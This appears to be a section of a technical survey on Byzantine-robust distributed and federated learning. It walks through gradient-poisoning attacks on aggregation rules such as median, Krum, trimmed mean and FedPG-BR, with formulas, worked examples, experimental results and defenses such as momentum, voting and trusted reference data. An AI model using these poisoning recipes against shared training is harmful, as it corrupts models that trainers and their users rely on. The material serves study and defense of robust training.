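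The median would be useless in this case even without an attacker, because it would return 0 in almost every round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, observed a similar failure on a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before. With no bad workers, rules based on the median reached only 75% accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common digits. Karimireddy and colleagues consider the noise close to normally distributed on standard image tasks with large samples, but expect heavier tails in language tasks.

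The theorem also assumes the largest possible number of bad workers. If only 5 of 25 are bad, they can at most lower the median to the eighth-lowest of the 20 honest values. If those values are normally distributed, this is about 0.31σ below the mean, so the attacker can reverse only the parameters with much smaller gradients.

### Getting Krum to select a reversed update

Against Krum, an attacker has to get a malicious update selected. All the bad workers send −εv̄, where v̄ is the average of the honest updates and ε is a small positive number. (Papers write this differently. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses a factor of 1.1 for what Xie and colleagues call ε = 0.1.)

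In their example with one parameter, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.217, and three malicious workers each send −0.1. Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbors, then selects the value with the lowest score. The nearest neighbors of each malicious value are its two copies, at distance zero, and the honest values 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.0244. The lowest score among the honest values is 0.0304, for the value 0, so Krum selects −0.1.

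The theorem for Krum assumes n = 2f + 3, again the largest number of bad workers that the rule permits. It has three further conditions:

- Every honest update lies within a distance ‖v̄‖ of the honest average v̄.
- Any two honest updates are at least ε‖v̄‖ apart.
- The number of honest workers is greater than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

Each malicious update has f − 1 copies at distance zero and only two honest neighbors, each at most (2 + ε)‖v̄‖ away, so its score is at most 2(2 + ε)²‖v̄‖². An honest update has n − f − 2 neighbors, all at least ε‖v̄‖ away, so its score is at least (n − f − 2)ε²‖v̄‖². With enough workers, the honest score is higher, and Krum selects −εv̄.

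The theorem applies only with more than 52 honest workers at ε = 0.5 and more than 884 at ε = 0.1. The second case implies a system of at least 1,767 workers, 882 of them bad.

The condition on distances from v̄ is also odd, given the argument that motivates the attack. It requires each honest error to be no longer than the average gradient, which is most plausible early in training. But that argument concerns the late stage, when errors are much longer than the gradient. The example with nine workers violates all three conditions, and Krum still fails on it. Xie and colleagues say that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

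### Ordinary inputs and ordinary outputs

An attack can stay within the honest range in its inputs, if the malicious updates resemble honest ones, or in its output, if the combined update resembles something an honest worker might have sent. The honest values in both examples have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the two attacks are easy to compare.

| | Median example | Krum example |
|---|---|---|
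| Malicious values | −4 and −2 | −0.1, three times |
| Their distance from the honest mean | 20.5σ and 10.5σ | 1.6σ |
| Output | −0.1, sent by an honest worker | −0.1, sent by the bad workers |
| Its distance from the honest mean | 1σ | 1.6σ |

Looking at the output alone would reveal neither attack. In the median example, a trainer who looked at the values before taking the median would immediately notice −4 and −2. The malicious inputs in the Krum example are harder to spot because they are only slightly further from the honest mean than the honest value 0.5, which is 1.4σ away.

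The attacker doesn't need outliers to shift the median, though. Two values of −0.11 would have produced the same result as −4 and −2, because the median depends only on the order of the values. A check for extreme values would therefore stop this version of the attack but not a more careful one.

Whether an input counts as ordinary also depends on what the trainer measures. With ε = 0.1, the malicious update is at a normal distance from the honest ones when honest errors are large, but it is no more than a tenth as long as the average honest update. Requiring a minimum length would exclude it. As with the attack by Baruch and colleagues, searching for identical updates would also exclude it, and adding noise to hide the copies would make Krum less likely to select them. Later attackers, including some who target reinforcement learning, instead tune the angle between the malicious update and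 the honest average.

### What the experiments add

Xie and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, each using 50 images per round. They started the attack after training had made some progress, and averaged ten runs of each experiment. In each round they replaced randomly chosen gradients (12 when testing the median, 11 when testing Krum) with −ε times the average of the rest. They plot the accuracies as curves and describe the outcomes in words, but give no table of final values.

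With the median, training failed at ε = 10 and ε = 0.1. It got stuck at ε = 0, where the bad workers sent only zeros, and succeeded at ε = −10, where they pushed in the right direction.

The failure at ε = 0.1 is more interesting than the one at ε = 10, because the proof relies on extreme values and the values here are tiny. It happens because when 12 of 25 values are identical, the median equals that value as long as at least one honest value lies on each side of it. Once the gradient is small, the honest values for most parameters lie on both sides of zero. The median is then −0.1 times the honest average for ε = 0.1. For ε = 0 it is exactly zero, which is why training got stuck. At ε = 0.1, both the individual values and the median are ordinary.

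For Krum, the four values of ε were 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10, and none of these tests met the conditions of the theorem. With only 14 honest workers, the condition on their number requires ε to be above 1.38, which rules out the first three values. The other two conditions together require ε to be below 2, which rules out 10.

The size of the honest errors gives a better explanation. Let G be the length of the gradient and R the length of a typical honest error. A malicious update has ten copies at distance zero and two honest neighbors, while an honest update has 12 neighbors at a squared distance of about 2R². If the errors are independent, Krum tends to select the malicious update when

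2 · [(1 + ε)²G² + (1 + ε(2 + ε)/14)R²] < 24R².

| ε | Honest workers the theorem requires | Honest error needed by this estimate | Result with 14 honest workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 884 | 0.33 of the gradient's length | Krum failed |
| 0.5 | more than 52 | 0.45 | Krum failed |
| 1 | more than 20 | 0.61 | Krum failed |
| 10 | theorem doesn't apply | 7.1 times | Krum withstood the attack |

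So the attack works with small samples even in a small system, and it becomes easier as the gradient shrinks. The theorem, with its limit on honest errors, does not show this. The estimate also shows how conservative Krum's guarantee is. This attack should fail once the gradient is more than about three times as long as a typical honest error, but the proof by Blanchard and colleagues requires a factor of 59.

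Earlier experiments had missed the weakness because they used different attacks. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against a reversed gradient scaled to a large length, which corresponds to a large ε. Yin and colleagues tested the median with workers whose training labels were wrong. Xie and colleagues suspect that these workers' values fell on both sides of the honest ones and partly canceled, whereas an effective attacker puts all its values on the same side.

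The experiments cover one small network and one dataset. Nearly half the workers are bad, and they know exactly what the honest workers sent. They could attack without that knowledge, as in the attack by Baruch and colleagues, but their number matters a great deal, at least for the median.

### A definition based on direction

Xie and colleagues propose to call an aggregation rule tolerant only if the expected output has a non-negative inner product with the true gradient:

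⟨g, E[F]⟩ ≥ 0.

Xie and colleagues' definition is weaker than the one by Blanchard and colleagues, which also limits how widely the output may vary. But Xie and colleagues apply theirs no matter how small the gradient is, and both the median and Krum fail to meet it.

The definition is useful as a warning, but meeting it doesn't make a rule good. A rule that always returns zero meets it and never trains anything. A rule that points the wrong way in nine rounds out of ten also meets it if it takes a big enough step in the right direction in the tenth. Xie and colleagues don't offer a rule that meets their definition and also learns well.

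The definition also doesn't account for how much harm an update does. Near a minimum the gradient is small, and a malicious update of −0.1 times the honest average is smaller still. Applying it raises the loss by about 0.1γ‖g‖², which may be far too little to notice. A model that has almost finished training could take many such steps before the harm mattered. For a single round, then, a negative inner product alone is a poor measure of the damage.

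### When repeated reversal matters

Suppose ordinary training removes 1% of the remaining distance to the minimum in each round. If the combined update is always −0.1 times the gradient, the distance instead grows by 0.1% per round. After 1,000 rounds it is 2.7 times the original distance, and after 5,000 rounds about 148 times.

The growth stops when the gradient is long enough for the filter to work again. For Krum with 11 bad workers among 25 and ε = 0.1, the estimate above implies that this happens when the gradient is about three times as long as a typical honest error R. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature μ, the extra loss at that point is ‖g‖²/2μ, or about 4.5R²/μ. The attack therefore does little harm where honest workers nearly agree or the loss is steeply curved. It can do a lot of harm where samples are small and the loss is flat, because the model can then move far before the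 gradient gets that long.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a more general result of the same form. If a training method ignores which worker sent which update in earlier rounds, then on some problems its error remains at least on the order of δσ²/μ however long it runs. Here δ is the attacker share and σ² is the variance of an honest gradient. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan are all methods of this kind.

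The damage also depends on how often the attacker succeeds. A reversed update with ε = 0.1 undoes only a tenth of an ordinary step, so Krum would have to select the attacker's update in more than ten of every eleven rounds for progress to stop. When attackers send extreme values against the median, the size of the error depends on the spread of the honest updates and not on the gradient. If 12 of 25 workers did this in only a tenth of the rounds, training would still stall where the gradient for each parameter is about 0.17σ.

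The reversed steps are also not always tiny, because some optimizers rescale the combined update to a fixed size. One is Muon, a recent optimizer that has done well on language models. Under such an optimizer, a reversed update a tenth as long as usual still leads to a full-sized step in the wrong direction.

Whether the attack reverses the combined update depends on the filter and on the share of attackers. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) tested inner-product manipulation on CIFAR-10 with five bad workers among 25. Their filter was a variant of the median that works on whole updates. The accuracy of gradient descent with updates rescaled to a fixed length fell from 49.0% to 42.3%. Muon, which reached 88.0% without an attack, was the most accurate of the four methods under this one. With eight bad workers, Muon reached 90.1% when the honest workers'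 data were nearly alike, but only 69.1% when they held very different mixes of classes.

The workers in all of these runs used momentum, the remedy Karimireddy and colleagues recommend. If each worker averages its gradients over about ten rounds, the variance of the honest updates falls to roughly a tenth, and the extra loss in the estimate for Krum falls by the same factor. A push that the bad workers repeat every round does not average out, so it stands out more clearly against the reduced variance.

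Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. They used 11 bad workers for inner-product manipulation, to strengthen the attack, and five for the other attacks. Momentum generally improved all the rules. Their own rule, centered clipping, did best. It limits how far each update may lie from the previous round's result, then averages the clipped updates. Under inner-product manipulation, its accuracy was close to that of training without attackers. However, 44% of the workers were bad in that test, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) points out that the proof for centered clipping holds only when the share is below 1/9.7, or about 10%, and that the rule needs to know the variance of the gradients in advance.

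Momentum also relies on the same workers being bad throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if different workers can be bad in each round, their lower bound applies to every method, with or without memory. Xie and colleagues replaced a new random selection of gradients in each round, so their experiments fall into this harder case. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which is easy in a company's own data center but much harder in a network where a volunteer can leave and return under another name.

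## Attacks fitted to the filter, including in federated reinforcement learning

Inner-product manipulation and the attack by Baruch and colleagues both use a formula to compute the malicious update, which often makes it smaller than the filter would allow. An attacker who can run the aggregation rule locally can instead test many candidate updates and send the most harmful one that the rule would accept.

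Most work on these attacks concerns federated learning, in which workers such as phones or hospitals train a shared model on private data that often differs between workers.

### Searching for the most harmful update

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, measure harm by how far the attack moves the model against the direction in which training would have taken it. Let w be the model that the trainer would obtain in a given round without the attack, and w′ the model it obtains with it. The vector s contains +1 for each parameter that would have risen and −1 for each that would have fallen. The attacker chooses its workers' contributions to

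maximize sᵀ(w − w′).

Against Krum, the attacker searches for a single number, λ. One bad worker sends the current model shifted by −λs, and the other bad workers send near-copies of that shifted model to make Krum more likely to select it. The attacker starts with a large λ and halves it until Krum would select the shifted model.

Attacking the median or the trimmed mean requires no search. As in *Fall of Empires*, the attacker sends values beyond all the honest ones on the harmful side. The trimmed mean discards them, but it also discards equally many honest values from the other end, so the average of the rest shifts toward the harmful side. An attacker who can't see the honest values sends values three to four standard deviations from its estimate of their mean. These are outside the honest spread, but neither rule checks for that.

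Fang and colleagues tested the attacks with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious. The table gives the error rates of a small neural network on MNIST.

| Rule | No attack | Bad workers send random values from the honest distribution | Attacker sees only its own workers | Attacker sees all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 28% | 32% |

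Random values from the honest distribution did almost no harm. The damage comes from pushing in a chosen direction.

The attacker also has to know the aggregation rule. In a test with a simpler model, an attack designed for the trimmed mean left Krum's error rate unchanged at 14%. An attack designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error rate only from 12% to 15%.

### No further away than honest workers are from each other

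Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, give two attacks that work without knowledge of the rule. All the bad workers send

m = v̄ + γp,

where v̄ is the average of the honest updates, p is a harmful direction and γ sets the size of the shift. Since robust rules tend to remove updates that lie far from the others, the attacker replaces the unknown rule with a limit on distance and takes the largest γ that satisfies it. The Min-Max attack requires

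maxᵢ ‖m − vᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖,

so the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The Min-Sum attack limits the sum of squared distances instead:

Σᵢ ‖m − vᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖².

The second condition is simpler than it looks. For any point, the sum of squared distances to the honest updates equals a constant plus the number of honest updates times the squared distance to their average. The condition therefore reduces to

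‖m − v̄‖ ≤ maxᵢ ‖vᵢ − v̄‖,

which means that the malicious update may be as far from the honest average as the furthest honest update. If honest errors are independent and about equally large, this allows a shift of about 1σ on every parameter. The corrected formula for the attack by Baruch and colleagues allows only 0.28σ with ten bad workers among 51.

Min-Max allows about the same shift in that case, but a larger one when honest errors point in opposite directions. If two honest updates lie on opposite sides of the average, each at distance R, they are 2R apart. A malicious update moved at right angles to the line between them can then be up to 1.73R from the average under Min-Max, but only R under Min-Sum. This fits the experiments, in which Min-Sum generally did more damage against Krum and Bulyan, which readily reject distant updates, and Min-Max did more against the trimmed mean.

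The direction of the attack matters as much as its size. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three directions: against the honest average, against the signs of that average, and against the standard deviation of each parameter. The third gives the attack by Baruch and colleagues with a fitted z. When tailored to MultiKrum on CIFAR-10, the three directions lowered accuracy by 14.2, 16.3 and 36.8 percentage points respectively. Against Krum on MNIST, pushing against the average raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while pushing against the signs lowered it by 24.1. An attacker can find the best direction by testing each one in a small simulated training run on its own workers' data.

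### What the attacker gains from knowing more

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also varied what the attacker knows. The next table gives the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, with 50 workers, ten of them malicious. Where the attacker didn't know the rule, the figure is for whichever of Min-Max and Min-Sum did more damage.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Knows the rule and all updates | Knows the rule only | Knows all updates only | Knows neither |
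|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 43.6 | 43.1 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| MultiKrum | 67.6% | 36.8 | 35.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 45.6 | 34.6 | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 45.8 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 38.7 |
| Median | 65.5% | 40.9 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 39.5 |

Hiding the honest updates from the attacker usually protected the model very little, because all the workers sampled the same kind of data and the attacker could estimate the honest updates from its own. But on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each worker holds one person's writing, the tailored attack on Krum lowered accuracy by 30.0 points when the attacker saw the honest updates and by only 2.9 when it didn't.

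Hiding the aggregation rule from the attacker helped Krum by about 13 points but barely helped the median. Against Bulyan, an attacker who knew neither the rule nor the honest updates did more damage than one who knew the rule, so the tailored attacks are not the worst possible. They fix the direction of the perturbation in advance and search only for its size.

Using fewer workers per round helped more. When the trainer used only ten of the 50, the loss for the trimmed mean under the best-informed attack fell from 45.8 to 14.0 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that many rounds then include hardly any bad workers.

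### Later attacks and a disputed ranking

*FedReview* (2024) found Min-Max and Min-Sum ineffective in practical federated learning, even without a defense, because the shift was too small. If an attacker shifts its update by γ against an honest average of length G, the update points backwards only when γ exceeds G. If a fifth of the workers do this, they reverse a plain average only when γ exceeds 5G. Both attacks limit γ by the spread of the honest updates, so they fail where honest workers largely agree. Such agreement is plausible when each worker trains for many steps before reporting, because much of the sampling error then averages out.

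Another weakness of attacks that are fitted afresh in each round is that their malicious updates can cancel each other across rounds. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) measured this on MNIST with the trimmed mean. For about the first 1,000 rounds of the attack by Fang and colleagues, only around 10% of the malicious values changed sign from one round to the next, and the model's error rate was high. Later, more than 40% changed sign in each round, so the updates canceled each other and the model recovered.

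Their own attack, PoisonedFL, picks one random direction at the start and keeps it throughout training. The attacker sees only the models that the trainer sends out, and makes its updates smaller if those models aren't drifting in the chosen direction. With one fake worker for every five honest ones, the model did about as well as random guessing, or worse, in 29 of 45 combinations of dataset and training method. The criticism that pushes cancel out doesn't apply to the attack by Baruch and colleagues, which shifts every parameter the same way in every round.

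*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) goes further and has each bad worker attack without communicating with the others. Each one estimates the honest spread from how far the shared model moves between rounds. In the stronger version, as the formulas define it, each bad worker shrinks its own trained model towards zero. The workers' models are nearly the same, so the bad workers still push in nearly the same direction. The table gives the accuracy lost on MNIST, in percentage points, when a fifth of the workers are bad or fake.

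| Defense | Fang and colleagues | Baruch and colleagues | Min-Max | Min-Sum | PoisonedFL | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 14.3 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 21.3 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| MultiKrum | 11.9 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| FLAME | – | 11.3 | 34.1 | 14.9 | 3.6 | 79.2 |
| FLTrust | – | 7.4 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Mouri and colleagues conclude that XFED outperforms existing attacks, but on MNIST it had a large advantage only against newer defenses such as FLAME, which groups updates by direction, discards suspicious ones and adds noise. Against the median, the 2019 attack still did the most damage. PoisonedFL also did much worse here than in its original tests, so the ranking depends heavily on the setup.

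FLTrust was the only defense that consistently withstood the attacks. Its trainer computes its own update from a small trusted dataset and compares the direction of each worker's update with it. The attacker can't shift this reference by fitting its updates to those of other workers.

Attackers can also use feedback from the aggregation process during training. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) describes an attack that uses this feedback to adjust the balance between doing harm and avoiding detection, and reports an average increase of 47.07% in attack success against nine robust aggregation rules. The newer attacks have not replaced the older ones as test cases. For example, *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tests its defense against Min-Max, Min-Sum and the attack by Baruch and colleagues with z = 1.5.

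### A filter for policy updates

In federated reinforcement learning, each worker runs the current policy in its own copy of an environment, such as a simulated robot. It records trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and uses their rewards to compute a gradient that indicates how the policy should change. It sends the trainer the gradient but not the trajectories. These gradients are very noisy, so an attacker can send one that is far from the true gradient but still within the range of honest workers' gradients.

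*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced a rule called FedPG-BR for this setting. Here σ is the greatest distance between the gradient from one trajectory and the true gradient. The trainer collects all updates that lie within 2σ of more than half of the workers' updates. It takes the one closest to their mean as the center, discards every update more than 2σ from that center and averages the rest. Before using the 2σ threshold, it tries one that tightens as workers average over more trajectories. The trainer also samples a few trajectories of its own to reduce the noise in its later steps.

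Fan and colleagues state that the filter never discards an honest update and that any bad update it accepts is at most 3σ from the true gradient. Both claims are true if the center is an honest update, but the rule doesn't ensure that. Suppose σ is 1 and the true gradient is 0. Five honest workers send 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1, and four bad ones send 3, 3, 1.3 and 3.3. The center is then 1.3, so the trainer discards the honest −1 and keeps the 3.3. The example requires the honest errors to be as large as possible and mostly in the same direction, so the problem may matter little in practice.

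In their tests, FedPG-BR did well with three bad workers out of ten. Even bad workers that knew the filter and shifted their updates by an estimated 3σ made the policy only marginally worse. But these attackers fitted only the size of the shift to the filter and didn't search for the most harmful direction.

### Maximizing the angle

The Normalized attack searches for both. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier attacks which maximize the distance between the combined updates before and after an attack can waste their effort, because the two may still point the same way. If A is the combined update without the attack and A′ the one with it, their attacker tries to

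maximize ‖ A/‖A‖ − A′/‖A′‖ ‖.

Dividing each update by its length leaves only its direction. If θ is the angle between the two updates, the expression equals 2 sin(θ/2), which ranges from 0 when they point the same way to 2 when they point in opposite directions.

The attacker can't solve this by following a gradient, because rules such as FedPG-BR change abruptly when they accept or reject an update. It searches in two stages instead. First it considers updates of the form

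A/‖A‖ + λΔ,

where Δ contains the reversed signs of the workers' average update. It adjusts λ in steps and keeps recalculating what the rule would output. It then fixes the resulting direction and adjusts the length of the update in the same way. Both stages require the attacker to know the aggregation rule, which Fang, Wang and Gong acknowledge as a limitation.

They tested the attack with 30 workers, nine of them malicious, on three control tasks. In Cart Pole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, for a reward of at most 500. In Lunar Lander, it fires a spacecraft's engines to land safely. Inverted Pendulum is another pole-balancing task, but the policy also chooses how hard to push, and the maximum reward is 1,000. By default, the attacker saw every worker's update.

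On Lunar Lander, the attack reduced the reward under the median from 219.3 to −33.3. On Cart Pole, the reward under FedPG-BR fell from 500 to 101.4. When the attacker saw only its own nine workers' updates, the reward still fell to 242.6. None of the other attacks tested, including one from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's paper, substantially harmed FedPG-BR.

FedPG-BR's distance limit is loose enough to allow this attack. If the filter accepts nine bad updates among 30, each 3σ from the true gradient, the average moves by 0.9σ, which can reverse any gradient shorter than that. Larger batches help by allowing a tighter threshold, but in the Cart Pole test each worker sampled only 16 trajectories per round. Fan and colleagues' convergence theorem requires at least 25 trajectories with 30 workers, so the attack doesn't contradict it.

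### Voting among separate policies

Fang, Wang and Gong also propose a defense. The trainer divides the workers into K groups by hashing their IDs, so the same ID always goes to the same group. Each group trains its own policy with a rule such as the median or FedPG-BR. The system then chooses each action by majority vote among the K policies. If actions are continuous, it uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the proposed actions. With five groups, FedPG-BR again scored 500 on Cart Pole under the Normalized attack.

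The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which a single bad worker controls its whole group's policy. The vote in a given situation can't change as long as the number of bad workers is at most

⌊(v₁ − v₂ − t)/2⌋,

where v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the two most popular actions without an attack. The term t is 1 if the second action would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With five groups, the guarantee covers two bad workers when the vote is unanimous and none when it is three to two. For continuous actions, it limits how far two bad workers can move the result to six times the largest distance between one policy's action and the combined action before the attack.

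The experiment had nine bad workers, so the guarantee doesn't explain the defense's success. The defense even held with 40% of the workers bad. Dividing the workers into groups doesn't reduce the average share of bad ones in each group. Perhaps the damaged policies make mistakes in different situations and are outvoted, but the experiments don't show this. An attacker who can create identities freely could also choose IDs that place its workers in the most useful groups.

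Each worker trains in only one group, so its workload doesn't grow. But each policy learns from only about a fifth of the workers, and the finished system has to run five policies for every decision. This takes little compute for Cart Pole, where the policy is a network with two hidden layers of 16 units. For a large language model, it would mean training and running five full copies. Majority voting would work for the final answers to math problems, but not for essays or long programs, where two good outputs rarely match.

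The tasks show that a filter based on distance can fail in reinforcement learning when workers' gradients are noisy, and the arithmetic behind this doesn't depend on model size. But they give little evidence of how much damage a language model would suffer. A control policy that starts from random weights can fail to learn at all, whereas a language model usually starts reinforcement learning with considerable ability. The Normalized attack is also designed only to make the policy perform badly, which a trainer would notice from the falling reward. The experiments don't test whether an attacker could teach a model one specific behavior while its reward stays high. The attacker also needs to send a gradient of its choice, which it can't do in systems such as INTELLECT-2, where workers send only rollouts.

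## How much hidden bias a filter must accept

Suppose 25 workers each send a value for one parameter, and the trainer knows that up to five of them may be bad. Twenty send 0 and five send 1. If bad workers sent the five ones, the honest mean is 0. If bad workers instead sent five of the zeros, the honest workers sent 15 zeros and five ones, and their mean is 0.25. The trainer receives the same 25 numbers in both cases, so any rule that uses only those numbers returns the same output, which is wrong in at least one case.

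### The smallest error a rule can guarantee

The same construction works for n workers of which up to f may be bad. Suppose f workers send 1 and the rest send 0. The honest mean is 0 if the workers sending 1 are bad, and f/(n − f) if they are honest and f of the others are bad. In the second case, the variance of the honest values is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². A rule that returns 0, as it should if all the honest workers sent 0, has a squared error of f²/(n − f)² in the second case, which is f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance.

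In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) describe aggregation rules by this ratio. A rule has robustness constant κ if the squared distance between its output and the honest mean never exceeds κ times the honest variance, whatever the bad workers send. They cite an earlier proof that κ can't be smaller than f/(n − 2f).

| Attacker share | Smallest possible κ | Resulting error, in honest standard deviations |
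|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.41 |
| 45% | 4.5 | 2.12 |

For small attacker shares, the error grows with the square root of the share, so reducing the share from 4% to 1% only halves the error. Adding workers doesn't help if the share stays the same. In the opening example, a trainer could hedge by returning 0.125, which is off by the same amount in both cases, but such a rule would also be wrong when all the honest workers agree.

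This can happen even when all honest workers draw from the same distribution, as an example from Karimireddy and colleagues shows. Let δ be the attackers' share of the n workers, and let ρ² limit the average squared distance between two honest updates, which is twice their variance. In the first scenario, nobody attacks, and each worker sends ρ/√δ with probability δ/2 and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is ρ√δ/2. In the second, the honest workers always send 0, and the attackers fake the rare large values, choosing at random how many to send. Without an attack, there are δn/2 large values on average, so at least half the time there are at most δn, few enough for the attackers to fake. The two scenarios then look identical, although the squared gap between their true means is δρ²/4.

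For example, suppose each of 100 workers sends 10 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, giving a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.2. If the honest workers instead all send 0, the true mean is 0, but up to ten bad workers can imitate the first case about 99% of the time. The theorem states the bound as δρ², four times what the proof establishes, but the unavoidable squared error is still proportional to the attacker share times the honest variance.

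The trainer can limit hidden bias more tightly if it knows more about the noise. With 1% of the workers bad, a difference of about 0.07σ between the two means can go undetected under the skewed distribution in the proof. If the trainer knows that honest errors are normally distributed, two populations can be indistinguishable only if their means differ by at most 0.025σ.

These limits apply to the update as a whole, not to each parameter separately. Suppose the honest errors are normal and independent across a million parameters, and a fifth of the workers are bad. With enough workers, the trainer could in principle detect any shift with a total length above about 0.64σ. Even under its cautious formula, the attack by Baruch and colleagues shifts every parameter by 0.28σ, for a total length of 280σ. The median and the trimmed mean therefore accept far more bias than necessary under these assumptions.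 Tests of how updates vary together, such as DnC, can remove some of this excess. But real errors are correlated, and an attacker can hide a longer shift in a direction where honest workers already vary a lot.

### Why differing data makes it worse

When workers hold different data, their gradients would differ even if each worker used all its data in every round. Ruan, Wang and Liu limit the average squared difference between a worker's true gradient and the overall one by G² + B²‖g‖², where g is the overall gradient. G covers differences that remain when training has converged, and B covers those that grow with the gradient. If σ² is the variance from sampling, training can stall once the squared length of the gradient has fallen to the order of

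κ(σ² + G²) / (1 − κB²).

If a fifth of the workers are bad, κ is at least 1/3. At that value, the floor doubles when B² is 1.5, and there is no guarantee when B² reaches 3.

They also prove a matching lower bound by constructing an aggregation rule that makes the largest error its κ allows in every round. The bound therefore shows that no better guarantee can follow from κ alone, though a specific rule such as the trimmed mean may still do better on a specific problem.

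Filtering is difficult in practice because an honest worker with unusual data looks like an attacker. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) uses earlier impossibility results to show that any robust learning algorithm becomes more vulnerable as data become more heterogeneous. Its example is hate speech moderation, where genuine users disagree about which words are abusive. Discarding outliers can then exclude a minority's view, and an attacker can always claim to belong to that minority. The argument no longer applies if the trainer has another way to know what honest contributions look like, such as a trusted dataset or, with rollouts, the policy that should have produced them.

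### Small biases add up

Even a constant shift of 0.36σ per round exceeds one worker's accumulated noise after about eight rounds. After 100 rounds, the shift totals 36σ, while the noise is about 10σ.

Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, tested whether this accumulation causes the damage. They ran the attack against the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, once as published and once with the sign of the shift alternating from round to round. The alternating shifts were just as large, but they canceled each other and training converged normally. In the published attack, the shifts in successive rounds had a cosine similarity of 0.94. The attacker computed each shift afresh, but they pointed almost the same way because the pattern of standard deviations on which the attack is based changes slowly during training.

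The lower bound that Karimireddy and colleagues prove for rules without memory uses two training problems, each with a bowl-shaped loss of curvature μ. In the first, all workers are honest, and in each round a random fraction δ/6 of them send an unusually large gradient. These gradients belong to the true average and shift the minimum away from 0 by σ√(δ/6)/μ. In the second, honest workers never send such gradients, so the minimum is at 0, but the bad workers fake them. With probability at least one half, the trainer receives the same collection of gradients in every round of both problems, so it misses the minimum in at least one of them. Stopping at the other problem's minimum adds δσ²/(12μ) to the loss, and more rounds don't reduce this.

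A trainer that records what each worker sends can easily distinguish the honest problem from the attacked one after a few hundred rounds. With an attacker share of 10%, every worker in the honest problem sends the large gradient in about 1.7% of rounds. In the attacked problem, a tenth of the workers each send it in about 17% of rounds and the others never do.

The proof requires at least 32 bad workers for a run of 1,000 rounds, so it covers only large systems. In experiments, far fewer were enough.

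### How momentum shrinks the hiding place

With momentum, the trainer doesn't have to keep records itself, because each honest worker sends a running average of its own gradients:

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁.

A gradient that is k rounds old has a weight of (1 − β)βᵏ in this average. If the errors in different rounds are independent, their variances add up to

(1 − β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …)σ² = σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β).

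The factor (1 − β)/(1 + β) also appears in newer proofs, such as the one in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026). With β = 0.9 the factor is 1/19, so the standard deviation falls to about 23% of its original value, and with β = 0.99 the standard deviation falls to about 7%.

When β is 0.9, the attacker must cut its constant shift from 0.36σ to 0.08σ to stay 0.36 standard deviations from the mean. If it keeps the old shift, its values are 1.6 standard deviations from the mean, on the same side for every parameter.

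Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum removes the floor when workers sample the same data, provided that longer runs use smaller steps and a β closer to 1. Attackers still slow training. Ignoring constants, the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy is proportional to 1/n + δ. With 25 workers, this sum is 0.04 without attackers and 0.24 if a fifth of the workers are attackers, so training takes about six times as long. With 1,000 workers and the same fraction of attackers, training takes about 200 times as long as it would without them, because the attackers cancel most of the benefit of having so many workers.

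Larger batches also shrink the honest spread. Averaging over 19 times as many examples reduces a worker's noise as much as a momentum of 0.9 does, but requires 19 times the computation. Momentum adds almost no computation, but it includes gradients that the worker computed when the model had different parameters.

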